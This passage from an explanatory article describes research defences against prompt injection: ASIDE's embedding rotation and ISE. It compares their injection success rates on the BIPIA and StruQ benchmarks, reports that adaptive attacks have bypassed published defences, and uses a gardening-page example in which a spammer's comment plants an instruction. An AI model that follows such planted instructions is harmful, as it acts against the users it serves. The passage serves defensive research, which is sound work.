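The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, so the model can distinguish data from instructions at every token. Injected text can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text came from. The model still needs fine-tuning to use the rotated embeddings, but the fine-tuning doesn't need to include examples of attacks.

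Zverev and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models with ordinary fine-tuning also had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining the tokens. The table shows the average success rate of injected instructions across four sets of tests.

| Tests | Ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
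| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, similar to training data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, different from training data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ISE made little difference here, although Wu and colleagues had reported strong results for it. Results from a probe may help explain why. With both ISE and ASIDE, the probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the start. In later layers, its accuracy stayed higher with ASIDE but dropped with ISE to about what it was for an ordinary model.

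Another experiment shows that ASIDE's rotation itself matters. When the researchers gave injected text the unrotated embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. ASIDE models scored close to ordinary models on usefulness, apart from a drop on one measure for Mistral.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the StruQ tests, ASIDE helped Mistral a great deal and Llama 2 7B hardly at all. Qwen3 also improved greatly, but the ordinary version's results varied so much between training runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. All four sets consist of fixed attacks, and StruQ's own results show that a defence can do much worse against optimised ones. Guo and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed published defences with stronger adaptive attacks.

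### Several speakers under one mark

All of these methods would give the gardening page a single mark. ASIDE, for example, would rotate Reyes's article, moss_42's comment and the spammer's request in the same way. That would help the model ignore the spammer's instruction, but it wouldn't show who said that spraying stops blight. If the user asked for a schedule based on the article, the model would still have to work out where the article ends. The marks also don't help with comments planted in training data, where there is no user or tool to distinguish.

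Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent more than two levels of authority. Developers could in principle also use rotations to mark speakers, with one for the article's author and others for the commenters. The software would need to know who wrote each token. A search tool could often get this from the page's HTML, but only if it recorded the names and where each person's words start and end before extracting the text.
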